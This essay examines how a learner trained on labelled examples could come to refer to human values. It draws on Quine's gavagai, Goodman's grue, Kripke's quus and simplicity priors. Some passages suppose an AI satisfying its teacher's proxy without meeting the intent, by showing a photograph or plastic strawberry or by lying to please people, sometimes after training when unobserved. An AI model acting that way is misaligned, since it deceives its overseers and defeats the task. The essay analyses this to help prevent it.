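# Fixing the reference of human values for a learner without shared concepts

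## What does it mean for a machine to refer to human values?

Reference is the relation between a word or mental representation and the thing it stands for. The name "Mount Kilimanjaro" refers to a mountain, and the word "strawberry" refers to a kind of fruit. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what makes this relation hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes two main views of proper names. Descriptivists think a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it, while causal theorists think it refers to a thing because a chain of use leads back to when someone gave that thing the name.

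The same question comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Nobody knows how to write out human values as program instructions, so designers teach them partly by example. They show a system good and bad cases and let it find what the good ones have in common. But any small set of good cases has many features in common, and the system may not sort things into the same categories as its teachers do.

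### The strawberry task

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) describes a small version of the problem. A webcam shows an AI a room with a pedestal. One person chooses objects, some of them strawberries, and sets them in front of the camera. Another person looks at the scene and presses a button whenever there is a strawberry on the pedestal. Later the AI has to use what it has learnt to put a strawberry on the pedestal.

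The strawberry is a deliberately ordinary example. In the companion article *Goal-concept identification* (2016), Yudkowsky sets aside the worry that the AI might rob someone to get a strawberry, and any philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. People know well enough what strawberries are, so long as nobody is trying to fool them, so if the teaching fails here, the reason is not that ethics is unclear.

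And it can fail. Suppose every strawberry in the demonstration came from a farm by way of a supermarket. The concept "strawberry" fits all the button presses. So does "fruit from a strawberry farm", and so does "thing that makes the person at the button think of strawberries". These are rival concepts: they agree on every example so far and disagree elsewhere, about a wild strawberry for instance, or a good plastic one. (The plastic one, where the label follows the judge's belief and not the fruit, is a difficulty of its own.)

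If the concept is "treats people well" instead of "strawberry", the first person stages scenes, such as a nurse explaining a procedure before starting it or a landlord keeping a deposit on a pretext. The second person presses the button for the nurse. Every press may also fit "follows the rules of the profession" or "leaves everyone in the room looking pleased". A botanist could at least settle whether a doubtful specimen is a strawberry, but nobody has comparable authority over what counts as kindness.

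### Examples, labels and hypotheses

Philosophers call teaching a word by pointing at instances *ostension*. Supervised learning is the machine form of ostension. The learner receives examples, each with a label (button pressed or button not pressed), and has a space of hypotheses, each a possible way of assigning labels to cases. Training selects a hypothesis that reproduces all or nearly all of the labels given so far.

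Labels alone don't tell a learner how to classify an unlabeled object. In a world of ten objects, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort them into strawberries and everything else. Labels on six of the objects rule out all but 2⁴ = 16 of these hypotheses. That removes over 98% of them, but the survivors are evenly split on each of the other four objects, with eight counting it as a strawberry and eight not. To favor one answer, the learner needs either a narrower space of hypotheses at the start or a rule for preferring some survivors to others. In a neural network, which keeps no list of hypotheses, training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. The preference among survivors lies somewhere in the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure.

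The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, though their nature has long been disputed. For the strawberry task, it is enough to treat a concept as a learner's way of sorting cases, including cases it has not met. The set of things a concept applies to is its *extension*. "Strawberry" and "fruit from a strawberry farm" have different extensions, but they differ only in cases that the demonstration does not include.

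What a learner can sort also depends on its *ontology*, the stock of objects, kinds and variables it uses to model the world. The article *Ontology identification problem*, from Arbital, a website that collected explanations of alignment problems, describes an AI tasked with making as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a precise definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but two things can still go wrong. We might be wrong about what the world is made of, as someone who knew about atoms but not nuclear physics would have been. Or we might be right about diamond but not know where to find it in the AI's model. A program that predicts a webcam's next image may contain a detailed model of the room in a format nobody can read, and there is no general rule for getting a count of diamonds from its code.

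The strawberry is in the same position, because the AI receives only a grid of pixels. Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) explains that the teacher means that a strawberry is a cause of the image, not that the pixels are a strawberry. An AI that learned the pixel concept could complete its task by holding a photograph of a strawberry up to the camera. The strawberry is therefore a *latent variable*, a quantity the learner infers rather than observes. Most of what people talk about is latent in this sense. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values are functions of latent variables, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. It adds that a latent variable may correspond to nothing in the world, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

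### Word, concept and goal

A machine that talks sensibly about strawberries or kindness uses the word correctly. It may also have the concept in its model of the world, so that it sorts new cases as we would, and the concept may govern what it does. It is easy to assume all three from the first. A confidence trickster has the word and the concept without the goal. He talks well about his victim's interests and understands them in detail, but acts against them.

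In the comments on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, a reader asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. The reply was that communicating a goal means giving the concept to an agent that will then optimise for it. A demonstration with a button does not guarantee that extra step.

Some language models have defined concepts correctly but failed to apply them reliably. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged whether an example fit the concept in a little over a quarter of cases, compared with the half it would get wrong by guessing. GPT-4o explained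 an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. These models are old now and the rates are little evidence about current ones, but any learner could define a concept correctly and still misapply it.

A gap between concept and action appears in simpler settings than ethics. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. They trained a simple decoder to read, from a model's internal activations, which move would bring it closest to the goal given what it had uncovered so far. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the decoder identified the best move while the model made a worse one. In under 2%, the model made the best move while the decoder identified a worse one. ("Value" in this work means expected future reward, not moral value.) The decoder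 shows that the network contains information about which move is best, but not that it has a concept of a good move. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct illustration, though in only three instances. When asked separately, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but it chose that direction anyway.

Language models in 2026 can discuss human values fluently. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave models a task that professional philosophers had already done, writing a marking scheme for the analysis of a moral dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, schemes by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84% and 89% of the points in the philosophers' schemes, with another model judging the overlap. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 86%, ahead of Gemini. Either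 fluency about moral considerations doesn't require a large or recent model, or the judge was generous. In both cases, the score wouldn't help anyone choose which model to trust with a decision.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the general worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Even if a model does understand moral reasoning, it might not act on that understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes moral competence, which is judging well, from moral agency, which is the capacity to act for moral reasons.

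Some evidence suggests that the values models express can differ from the ones they act on. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified over 600 answers to classic dilemmas by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, against roughly 20% of people's. Stated reasons and choices mostly agreed, but a few models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage justifications for choices typical of lower stages. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.32 between the values ten models endorsed on a questionnaire and the options they picked in 3,000 everyday situations taken from Reddit. When told to pick the option that expressed a named value, four of the models did so 88.7% of the time, so failure to recognise the value can't be the main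 explanation for the low correlation.

The 0.32 shouldn't be given too much weight, since the 47 people who took the same tests reached only 0.41. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) also criticizes earlier studies of this gap for relying on multiple-choice questions, which Huang and colleagues used too. A model that says on a questionnaire that it keeps its word, and chooses sensibly in a vignette, may or may not act accordingly when given real tasks. Current models probably do have something close to the human concepts in their models of the world, but whether those concepts guide their actions is an open question.

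### Not yet known, or not settled

The AI that has only seen strawberries from farms can't tell from its examples whether "strawberry" covers wild ones. There is an answer, since the person at the button would press it for a wild strawberry without hesitating, and one more example would help the AI find it. This is a case of *underdetermination*, where the evidence so far does not settle which concept the teacher means, though there may be a fact of the matter.

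A worse problem for "treats people well" is that there may be no settled answer about whether "people" includes chimpanzees. Arbital's discussion of ontology describes a case in which we know all the relevant facts about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities, including that it can reason about means and ends and has some empathy, but lacks recursive language. We might still not know whether to count it as a person, because the category developed around typical humans, without this case in mind. If nothing in our usage or our minds has settled the answer, the word suffers from *indeterminacy*, and a further example would set the boundary rather than reveal an existing one. Someone who believes that moral truths are independent of what people think will dispute this example and say that there is an answer about chimpanzees that we have yet to find.

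Asking the teacher more questions can supply missing evidence about what "human values" refers to. But if there is no fact to find, whoever happens to answer those questions decides what the term refers to.

### How much a learner shares

A learner can share our concepts to a greater or lesser degree, and what it takes to share a concept is disputed. Rey's *Concepts* (1998) reports a view on which people share the concept of water because they interact with H₂O and defer to experts, whatever goes on inside them. By that standard, a machine whose internal workings are very unlike ours might still share our concepts. For the strawberry task, the internal workings matter more, because the AI will act on its own way of sorting things.

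A foreign adult shares nearly everything with English speakers, including the concept, and needs only the English word. She may still differ from them over what "treats people well" means, for example how frank to be or what a host owes a guest. A child lacks many of the concepts but has human senses and needs, and makes mistakes that adults recognise. He may call a raspberry a strawberry, but he won't suppose that "strawberry" means strawberries before a certain day and scarves after it.

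Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and structured. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the error. The same questions are a valid test for a machine if it could misunderstand in the same ways we do. A passed test is weaker evidence of understanding when the learner has less in common with us.

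A network trained on human text falls somewhere in the middle, and there is evidence on both sides. In Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the models' average ranking of ten broad values correlated at 0.99 with the human average, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The test was coarse, and language models had written the options, but an alien mind would be unlikely to produce this result. On the other hand, no person makes the mistake GPT-4o made with rhymes.

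An alien learner would have neither human text nor a human body, and might divide the world into different objects than we do. *The Pointers Problem* suggests that it would still form a concept of trees, because trees recur all over the Earth and examining one tells you about others. The same reasoning presumably applies to strawberries, but much less obviously to "rude" or "fair".

### What might fix the reference

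The simplest hope is that enough varied examples will fix the reference by themselves. If several hypotheses still fit the examples, a preference for simpler ones might choose among them, and "strawberry" looks simpler than "strawberry until Thursday". On a causal theory of reference, the AI's contact with actual strawberries might fix what its word refers to, even if its beliefs about them are wrong. Perhaps learners that model the same world well must arrive at the same concepts, so the teacher would only have to label a concept the AI already has. Engineers could also find the strawberry concept inside the network and connect the goal to it directly. Or the AI might share enough human biases, and ask enough questions, for pointing to work as it does between people. Each of these approaches could work for "strawberry" and fail for "treats people well", and there may be nothing definite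 for some value words to refer to.

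## Can examples alone single out one concept?

If the world has 16 objects instead of ten, there are 65,536 possible concepts, and labels on six of the objects leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, that fit. As before, exactly half of these remaining concepts include any given unlabelled object.

Each further label reduces the number of concepts that fit, but the remaining concepts still split evenly on every unlabelled object. This is because changing how a concept classifies one unlabelled object produces another concept that fits the labels equally well, so the remaining concepts come in pairs that differ on that object. After 15 labels, two concepts remain, and they classify the sixteenth object differently. The teacher can label that one too, but then the learner has a complete list and nothing left to predict. The teacher also can't label objects that don't exist yet, such as next year's strawberries.

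A learner does much better if it rules out most hypotheses in advance. If it orders the 16 objects from least to most red and allows only concepts of the form "everything from this position onwards", it has 17 to choose from, including the one that applies to nothing. If the teacher then rejects objects 2, 5 and 8 and accepts objects 11, 13 and 16, the boundary must fall just before object 9, 10 or 11. The three remaining concepts agree about eight of the ten unlabelled objects. Six labels can narrow the choice this far only because the learner had already ruled out 65,519 concepts without any evidence against them. The right concept may be among those if redness is a poor guide to strawberries.

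A teacher who labelled all 16 objects would need no such restriction, and would at least settle which of them the concept covers. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought even this was too optimistic, because the teacher and the learner may not agree about what the objects are.

### Gavagai

Quine's *Translation and Meaning* (1960), the second chapter of *Word and Object*, describes an imaginary linguist who has to translate an unknown language with no interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. A few well-chosen situations rule out "White" and "Animal". The linguist is in much the same position as the AI watching the pedestal, with the speaker's assent in place of the button.

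Suppose the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?". The two one-word sentences then match, but Quine argues that the words inside them may still apply to different things. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part (such as an ear that is still on the rabbit) and a rabbit stage (a brief slice of the rabbit's life). Someone whose word applied to undetached rabbit parts would therefore assent on all the same occasions.

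Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. The linguist's natural next step is to point to the ear and then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts, so a "yes" seems to show that the speaker is talking about whole rabbits.

But the linguist had to ask the question in the local language, and so had to decide which local expression means "is the same as". *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the expression might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case someone talking about rabbit parts would be right to answer "yes". Counting the gavagai doesn't settle the question either, because the linguist can adjust the translation of the number words in the same way.

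| "Gavagai" applies to | "Same" means | "There is one gavagai here" means |
|---|---|---|
| rabbits | is identical to | there is one rabbit here |
| undetached rabbit parts | is part of the same rabbit as | the rabbit parts here all belong to one rabbit |
| rabbit stages | is a stage of the same rabbit as | the rabbit stages here all belong to one rabbit |

Quine concluded that there is no fact about what the speaker means. This goes further than ordinary underdetermination, in which there is a fact but the linguist's evidence doesn't settle it. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replied that translation is a special case. He argued that even all the physical facts about the world, including everything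 the speaker is disposed to say, don't determine which translation is right, and that there are no further facts that could.

That reply depends on an unusual view of reference. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains that for Quine, saying a stranger's word refers to rabbits only means that some translation that fits the stranger's behaviour pairs the word with our "rabbit". If another translation fits equally well but pairs the word with something else, no fact settles which is correct. Quine made an exception for one's own language, in which "rabbit" trivially refers to rabbits. On this view, a designer who asks what an AI's internal signal for strawberries refers to is asking how to translate the signal, and several translations may be equally good.

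### What compound phrases rule out

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the linguist has more evidence than Quine allowed, because speakers combine words. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) reconstructs the argument with a brown rabbit that has one white foot, which nobody would call a white gavagai. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, the foot would seem to count as a white gavagai, so anyone who interprets the word that way has to explain what "white" applies to.

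Suppose "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", and a brown rabbit has a white foot. If the word for "white" applies to everything white, the foot counts as a white gavagai, even though the rabbit is brown. Restricting the word to parts of white rabbits would fix this case, but then nobody could use it to talk about a white house. If the word instead applies to the parts of any white thing, the problem returns, because the foot is itself a white thing and its parts count as white gavagais.

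Jerry Fodor added a case with two nouns. A piece of a rabbit's ear is part of both a rabbit and an ear. If "rabbit" applied to parts of rabbits and "ear" to parts of ears, then "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true, but no speaker would assent to it.

Williams tries to defend Quine by letting the meaning of "white" depend on the noun. "White" applies to a part if the whole it belongs to is white on the outside, and the noun determines which whole matters. In "white rabbit" it is the rabbit, and in "white ear" it is the ear. This answers Evans's objection but does not clearly answer Fodor's, which Williams accepts is a serious problem for the parts reading. The reading of "rabbit" as applying to momentary rabbit stages is easier to defend. Williams writes out rules for a fragment of English with this reading, in which "was running" is true of a stage if an earlier stage of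 the same rabbit was running. With some care over tenses and counting, these rules seem to predict what speakers would accept in all but very unusual contexts.

Evans has a good argument against the simplest version of the parts reading, and teachers can use it, because labels for "white rabbit" and "rabbit's ear" carry information about "rabbit" that labels for "rabbit" alone do not. But the argument gives no general guarantee, because a defender can often complicate the rival reading until it fits the new phrases too. The main objection to that reading is then its complexity. According to Williams, Evans thought Quine had neglected simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning. That may well be right, but appealing to simplicity means relying on something besides the examples.

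### Shuffling the whole language

Quine later relied on a different argument, which needs no adjustments to "same". Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, describes it as an almost mechanical procedure. It starts with a proxy function, a rule that assigns every object one object as its proxy and never assigns two objects the same proxy. The procedure then reinterprets the language so that each name refers to the proxy of the object it originally referred to, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the objects it originally applied to.

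Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, gives an example in which London's proxy is Mount Everest, Everest's is the Moon, and the Moon's is London. To see the whole effect, suppose that nothing else exists, that only London is foggy, and that the Moon shines on the other two.

| Expression | Ordinary reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
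| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | London | Everest |
| "is a mountain" | Everest | the Moon |
| "shines on" | Moon–London, Moon–Everest | London–Everest, London–Moon |

"London is foggy" is still true, because "London" now refers to Everest and "is foggy" now applies only to Everest. "Everest is foggy" is still false, because "Everest" now refers to the Moon. "The Moon shines on London" is still true, because it now concerns the pair London–Everest, which is on the new list for "shines on". "Exactly one thing is foggy" is also still true.

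The same holds for every sentence in the language, however many objects there are. An object belongs to a predicate's old extension exactly when its proxy belongs to the new one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Complex sentences are built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "every", so they keep their truth values too. Evans's objection doesn't apply here, because the objects in the new extensions of both "white" and "rabbit" are exactly the proxies of the white rabbits.

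A correct interpretation has to give "London is foggy" the right truth value in every possible situation, including ones where the fog has lifted. As Nimtz explains, a defender of the permutation argument can meet this requirement by applying the proxy function separately to each situation. Hilary Putnam, who made the argument famous, used a version of this with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In worlds like ours, where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, his reinterpretation makes "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual reference. In all other worlds, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as the original.

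Jody Azzouni points out that Putnam was careful to begin with the constraints a theory of reference must meet, including a set of sentences whose truth values are fixed. The shuffled interpretation meets these constraints as well as the ordinary one does. David Lewis replied that some groupings of things are more natural than others, and so are better candidates for reference.

### Why the shuffle may not matter

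Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, questions the assumption that an assignment of reference is correct whenever it keeps every sentence's truth value. Without that assumption, the shuffle does not show that reference is indeterminate. Nobody has shown that the assumption is true, and something might tie individual words directly to things. This objection seems right. It does not identify the tie, but it shows that the mathematics alone cannot rule one out.

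Bostrom also doubts that the shuffled and unshuffled accounts are rivals, since each can be converted directly into the other. He makes a similar complaint about Gerald Massey's translation scheme, which interprets speakers who seem to assert something as denying its opposite. He compares the scheme to a physics in which dropped objects fall upwards and "upwards" means downwards.

Reynolds raises a different objection, that the two interpretations are not supported by the same evidence. Someone who came to believe that Everest had never existed could still look out of a window and assent to "London is foggy". They would not assent to the shuffled translation, which amounts to "Everest is the proxy of something foggy". This is awkward for Quine, who held that evidence bears on whole sentences and that the shuffle does not change it. The objection has less force against someone who describes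 the shuffle as a mathematical fact about the language and does not offer the shuffled sentence as a translation.

Nimtz thinks Quine's own account of language rules out the more far-fetched proxies. People stop saying "It's raining" when the rain stops, whereas no change in the weather would make them give up "Tigers are carnivores". And a hiker who shouts "A tiger!" is reacting to one particular part of the scene. Nimtz concludes that an acceptable proxy has to be where the original is, so a tiger's surface or its centre of gravity might qualify, but a number or a distant mountain would not. That would leave a handful of candidates in the same place, which is much closer to the gavagai case.

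This needs the premise that a word for an observable thing refers to something in the part of the scene that prompts people to use it. Quine would have rejected that premise, since he thought stimulation prompts whole sentences and the objects could be swapped without anyone noticing. Most people will find the premise more plausible than the conclusion Quine avoids by rejecting it. But the premise is about what causes people to use a word, and no list of true sentences could supply it.

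### Is behaviour the only evidence?

The most common complaint against Quine is that he counted only behaviour as evidence of meaning. People seem to know what they mean in a way that no observer does, and several philosophers, including John Searle, have taken this as a reason to reject his conclusion. Bostrom adds that a translator should credit speakers with psychologically plausible beliefs. This principle would count heavily against interpreting a community as thinking in rabbit stages. It helps less with an AI, because nobody knows which thoughts are plausible for a neural network as well as they do for people.

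George thinks the charge of behaviourism concedes too much to Quine. Before anyone can ask whether behaviour is enough, Quine has to say which behaviour he means, and George thinks he never does. The evidence is supposed to be assent, which has to be observable and so can't be inner agreement. Quine once suggested identifying assent with activity in the muscle fibres, but people can't ordinarily see that. The button in the strawberry task raises a related difficulty, because anyone can see the press but not the judgement behind it.

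With a machine, there is a simpler reason to look beyond behaviour, which is that engineers can read every weight and activation in the network. Two networks that label every photograph identically may compute the labels differently. Quine believed that the physical facts settle every question that has an answer, and a network's internal workings are as physical as its output. These internal differences may or may not be differences in reference, but there is no good reason to exclude them from the start.

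The AI learning from the teacher, by contrast, cannot look inside her head and has only the scenes and the button presses as evidence. Quine's limit on the evidence is doubtful as an account of what meaning is, but it describes this learner's situation quite accurately.

### Grue and quus

Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always turn up together, but Nelson Goodman's example concerns concepts that agree on every case examined so far and differ on later ones. Something is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect the first emerald dug up after the date to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect it to be blue.

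Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Suppose someone grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" covers things that are examined before the date and blue, or not examined before it and green. They would have to define our word "green" as "examined before the date and grue, or not examined before it and bleen".

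The count of 1,024 concepts showed that the labels do not determine how to classify unseen cases. Goodman's example shows that telling the learner to continue in the same way does not settle those cases, because what counts as the same way depends on the concepts the learner already has. Waiting does not solve the problem either, because the first emerald after the date will refute one of the two hypotheses, but there is always another version of "grue" with a later date.

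Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, raised the same problem about the teacher. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. Her earlier sums fit addition, but they fit another operation, *quus*, equally well. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so its answer here is 5. Kripke asked what fact about her, before she was asked, made "plus" mean addition rather than quus.

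Kripke argued that even if she was disposed to say 125 all along, this does not settle which rule she was following. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, her answers will differ from the ones her own rule requires. A theory that defines her rule by the answers she is disposed to give would count those mistakes as correct applications of some other rule.

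This applies to the person at the button, who would press it for a convincing plastic strawberry. If "strawberry" means whatever she would press for, the plastic one is a strawberry and she has made no mistake.

Bostrom mentions quus as a possible case of small-scale indeterminacy, which could remain even if Quine's large-scale kind is an illusion. He says he thinks he knows how to solve such problems, but does not give the solution. Of all these arguments, Kripke's may be the hardest to answer. Most people are more certain that they mean addition by "plus" than of any step in his reasoning, which is some reason to believe that something fixes the rule. But a person's past answers do not fix it, and if Kripke is right, a complete list of the answers she would give does not fix it either.

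### Harmless and harmful rivals

A designer needs to worry only about rival concepts whose differences could affect what the machine does. For a given learner and task, two rival concepts are *harmful* if some action the learner could take would succeed under one and fail under the other, and *harmless* otherwise.

Suppose a machine's task is to put a gavagai on the pedestal, where "gavagai" could mean either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". This ambiguity is harmless because any action that puts a rabbit there also puts undetached rabbit parts there, and the machine cannot deliver the parts separately, since a part cut from the rabbit is no longer undetached. The ambiguity between "strawberry" and "strawberry or convincing plastic strawberry" is harmful because the machine could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, which succeeds only under the second concept.

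Whether the difference in meaning matters can depend on the task. If the instruction is to produce as many gavagai as possible, a machine that counts rabbits might breed many small ones, while a machine that counts rabbit parts might breed a few giants. They would behave alike only if the second machine counted all the parts of one rabbit as one. Changing the meanings of "gavagai", "same" and "one" together is harmless, but a learner that changes only one of them may behave differently.

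Proxy functions pass the test for the same reason. An engineer can say that the network's strawberry signal refers to the Moon, and reinterpret every other signal to match, but the camera and the robot arm will work exactly as before and still put a strawberry on the pedestal. "Green" and "grue" fail the test once the machine has to choose an emerald that nobody examined before the date, and addition and quus fail it once the machine has to compute a large enough sum.

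New abilities can also make a harmless rival concept harmful. A machine that can only choose from a tray of real fruit cannot act on the difference between a strawberry and a plastic copy. If someone later gives it a mould and red paint, it could make the copy. So a designer checking for harmful rivals has to consider what the machine will be able to do later, as well as what it could do during training.

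A learner that confuses "treats people well" with "leaves everyone in the room looking pleased" could do harm even with modest abilities, because a nurse can please a whole room by lying about a diagnosis. If the teacher knows that the nurse is lying, she can stage this scene and not press the button, and that one label rules out the second concept. The same method fails for a convincing plastic strawberry, because the teacher mistakes it for a real one and presses the button.

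## Does a preference for simple hypotheses settle it?

If the strawberry demonstration includes no imitation fruit, every button press fits both "strawberry" and "thing with a strawberry's surface", which also covers good plastic copies. These are harmful rivals, and no number of ordinary strawberries will separate them. "Strawberry" seems the simpler idea, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses might choose it, depending on how the learner measures simplicity.

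### Measuring simplicity in bits

A standard measure of simplicity is the length of a computer program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares two strings in Python. A program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever is longer because it also has to count to ten. Similarly, the complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest program that classifies objects as the concept does.

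A *simplicity prior* gives a hypothesis of K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ before any data arrive, so each extra bit halves the weight. That weight is also the chance of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, on this idea in 1964. A learner using it considers every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight at first, and then shifts weight towards those that predict the data well.

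Suppose the shortest program for "strawberry" is 40 bits long and the shortest for "thing with a strawberry's surface" is 55. (Real ones would be far longer, but only the difference matters.) The prior then favours "strawberry" by 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to 1. Data change the odds between two hypotheses only when one predicts the data better than the other. Both of these predict every label perfectly, so the odds are still 32,768 to 1 after ten thousand strawberries. If these were the right lengths, the preference for simple hypotheses would settle the question in favour of "strawberry", even though the examples could not.

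### Changing the language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the language above has a built-in command for "fruit", and another language has to build that command from others, which takes 20 bits. The program for the surface concept never uses the command, so it is the same length in both languages.

| Language | "strawberry" | "thing with a strawberry's surface" | Odds |
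|---|---|---|---|
| With a command for "fruit" | 40 bits | 55 bits | 32,768 to 1 for "strawberry" |
| Without one | 60 bits | 55 bits | 32 to 1 against "strawberry" |

Twenty bits is about two and a half typed characters, so a tiny difference between languages can reverse a very strong preference.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language can change a string's complexity. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that |K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x. Adding an interpreter for B, written in A, to the front of any program in B gives a program in A with the same output. The complexity in A is therefore at most the complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter.

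The constant hardly matters for a string of billions of bits. But an interpreter of only a thousand characters takes up 8,000 bits, and our two concepts differed by only 15. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the order of choice matters. The complexity per symbol comes out the same in any two fixed languages as strings get longer, but if we fix a string before choosing the languages, its two complexities can differ by any amount. A designer worried about two particular concepts is in the second situation.

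Rathmanner and Hutter, who defend Solomonoff induction, accept this for short data. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), they write that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some language makes that continuation the most probable. They think prior knowledge largely removes the problem, because a learner that first takes in all scientific knowledge is never working from short data. This should help a great deal in ruling out hypotheses that conflict with some of that knowledge, but it can't help the learner choose between two concepts that agree on all of it.

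### A limit on mistakes

A better defence of the simplicity prior is that it limits how often the learner can be wrong. Suppose the learner predicts each label before seeing it, and the correct concept takes 40 bits to describe. That concept starts with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and never loses any, because it predicts every label correctly. The learner therefore gives the whole sequence of correct labels a probability of at least 2⁻⁴⁰. Each time the learner gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most 40 times. Sterkenburg sets out the general theorem behind this.

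In the language without "fruit", the limit is 60. By this count, using the worse language adds at most 20 mistakes over the learner's whole life, which is very few.

But the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A learner with the surface concept makes none while the camera shows only real fruit. It could make its first mistake after training, when someone gives it a mould and red paint and nobody is checking. The limit also applies only to mistakes about labels. If plastic strawberries fool the teacher into pressing the button, "thing with a strawberry's surface" predicts her presses better than "strawberry" does, so a perfect record isn't evidence that the learner has the concept she meant.

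Also, no program can compute K for every string, so any machine we build has to approximate it. Neth argues that this undermines another common reply, that learners using different languages will almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. The reply is correct for ideal Solomonoff learners but fails for computable ones, as Neth shows with an argument of Hilary Putnam's. For any computable learner, a fairly simple program can generate a sequence of zeros and ones by running the learner at each step and writing down whichever symbol it assigned the lower probability. The learner never predicts this sequence better than a coin toss would, so every computable learner gives no weight at all to some computable pattern. The patterns given no weight may differ between two approximations, whose predictions may then disagree forever, or even move further apart, as they receive the same evidence.

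### Simple for whom?

In Goodman's example, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "grue" simpler than "green". Neth's modern version uses a "gruesome" computer with the odd operations built in.

The difficulty is more general, because any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. Suppose a learner initially gives "grue" a probability of 1/4 and "green" a probability of 1/1,024. In a code where "grue" has a two-bit name and "green" a ten-bit name, this learner favours the shorter description. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) concludes that "simplicity" can stand for any preference we have.

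They illustrate this with a rule on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round after 18. The rule takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the learner has to say where it takes 0. The natural guess is that every number goes to itself, so the answer is 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three cases and takes 0 to 9. Family size doesn't favour the natural guess, because it is one of 361 rules of the form ax + b, and the cubic is one of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The cubic family seems contrived to us, and someone did choose it to fit the data, but a learner that had started with that family would have no reason to think so.

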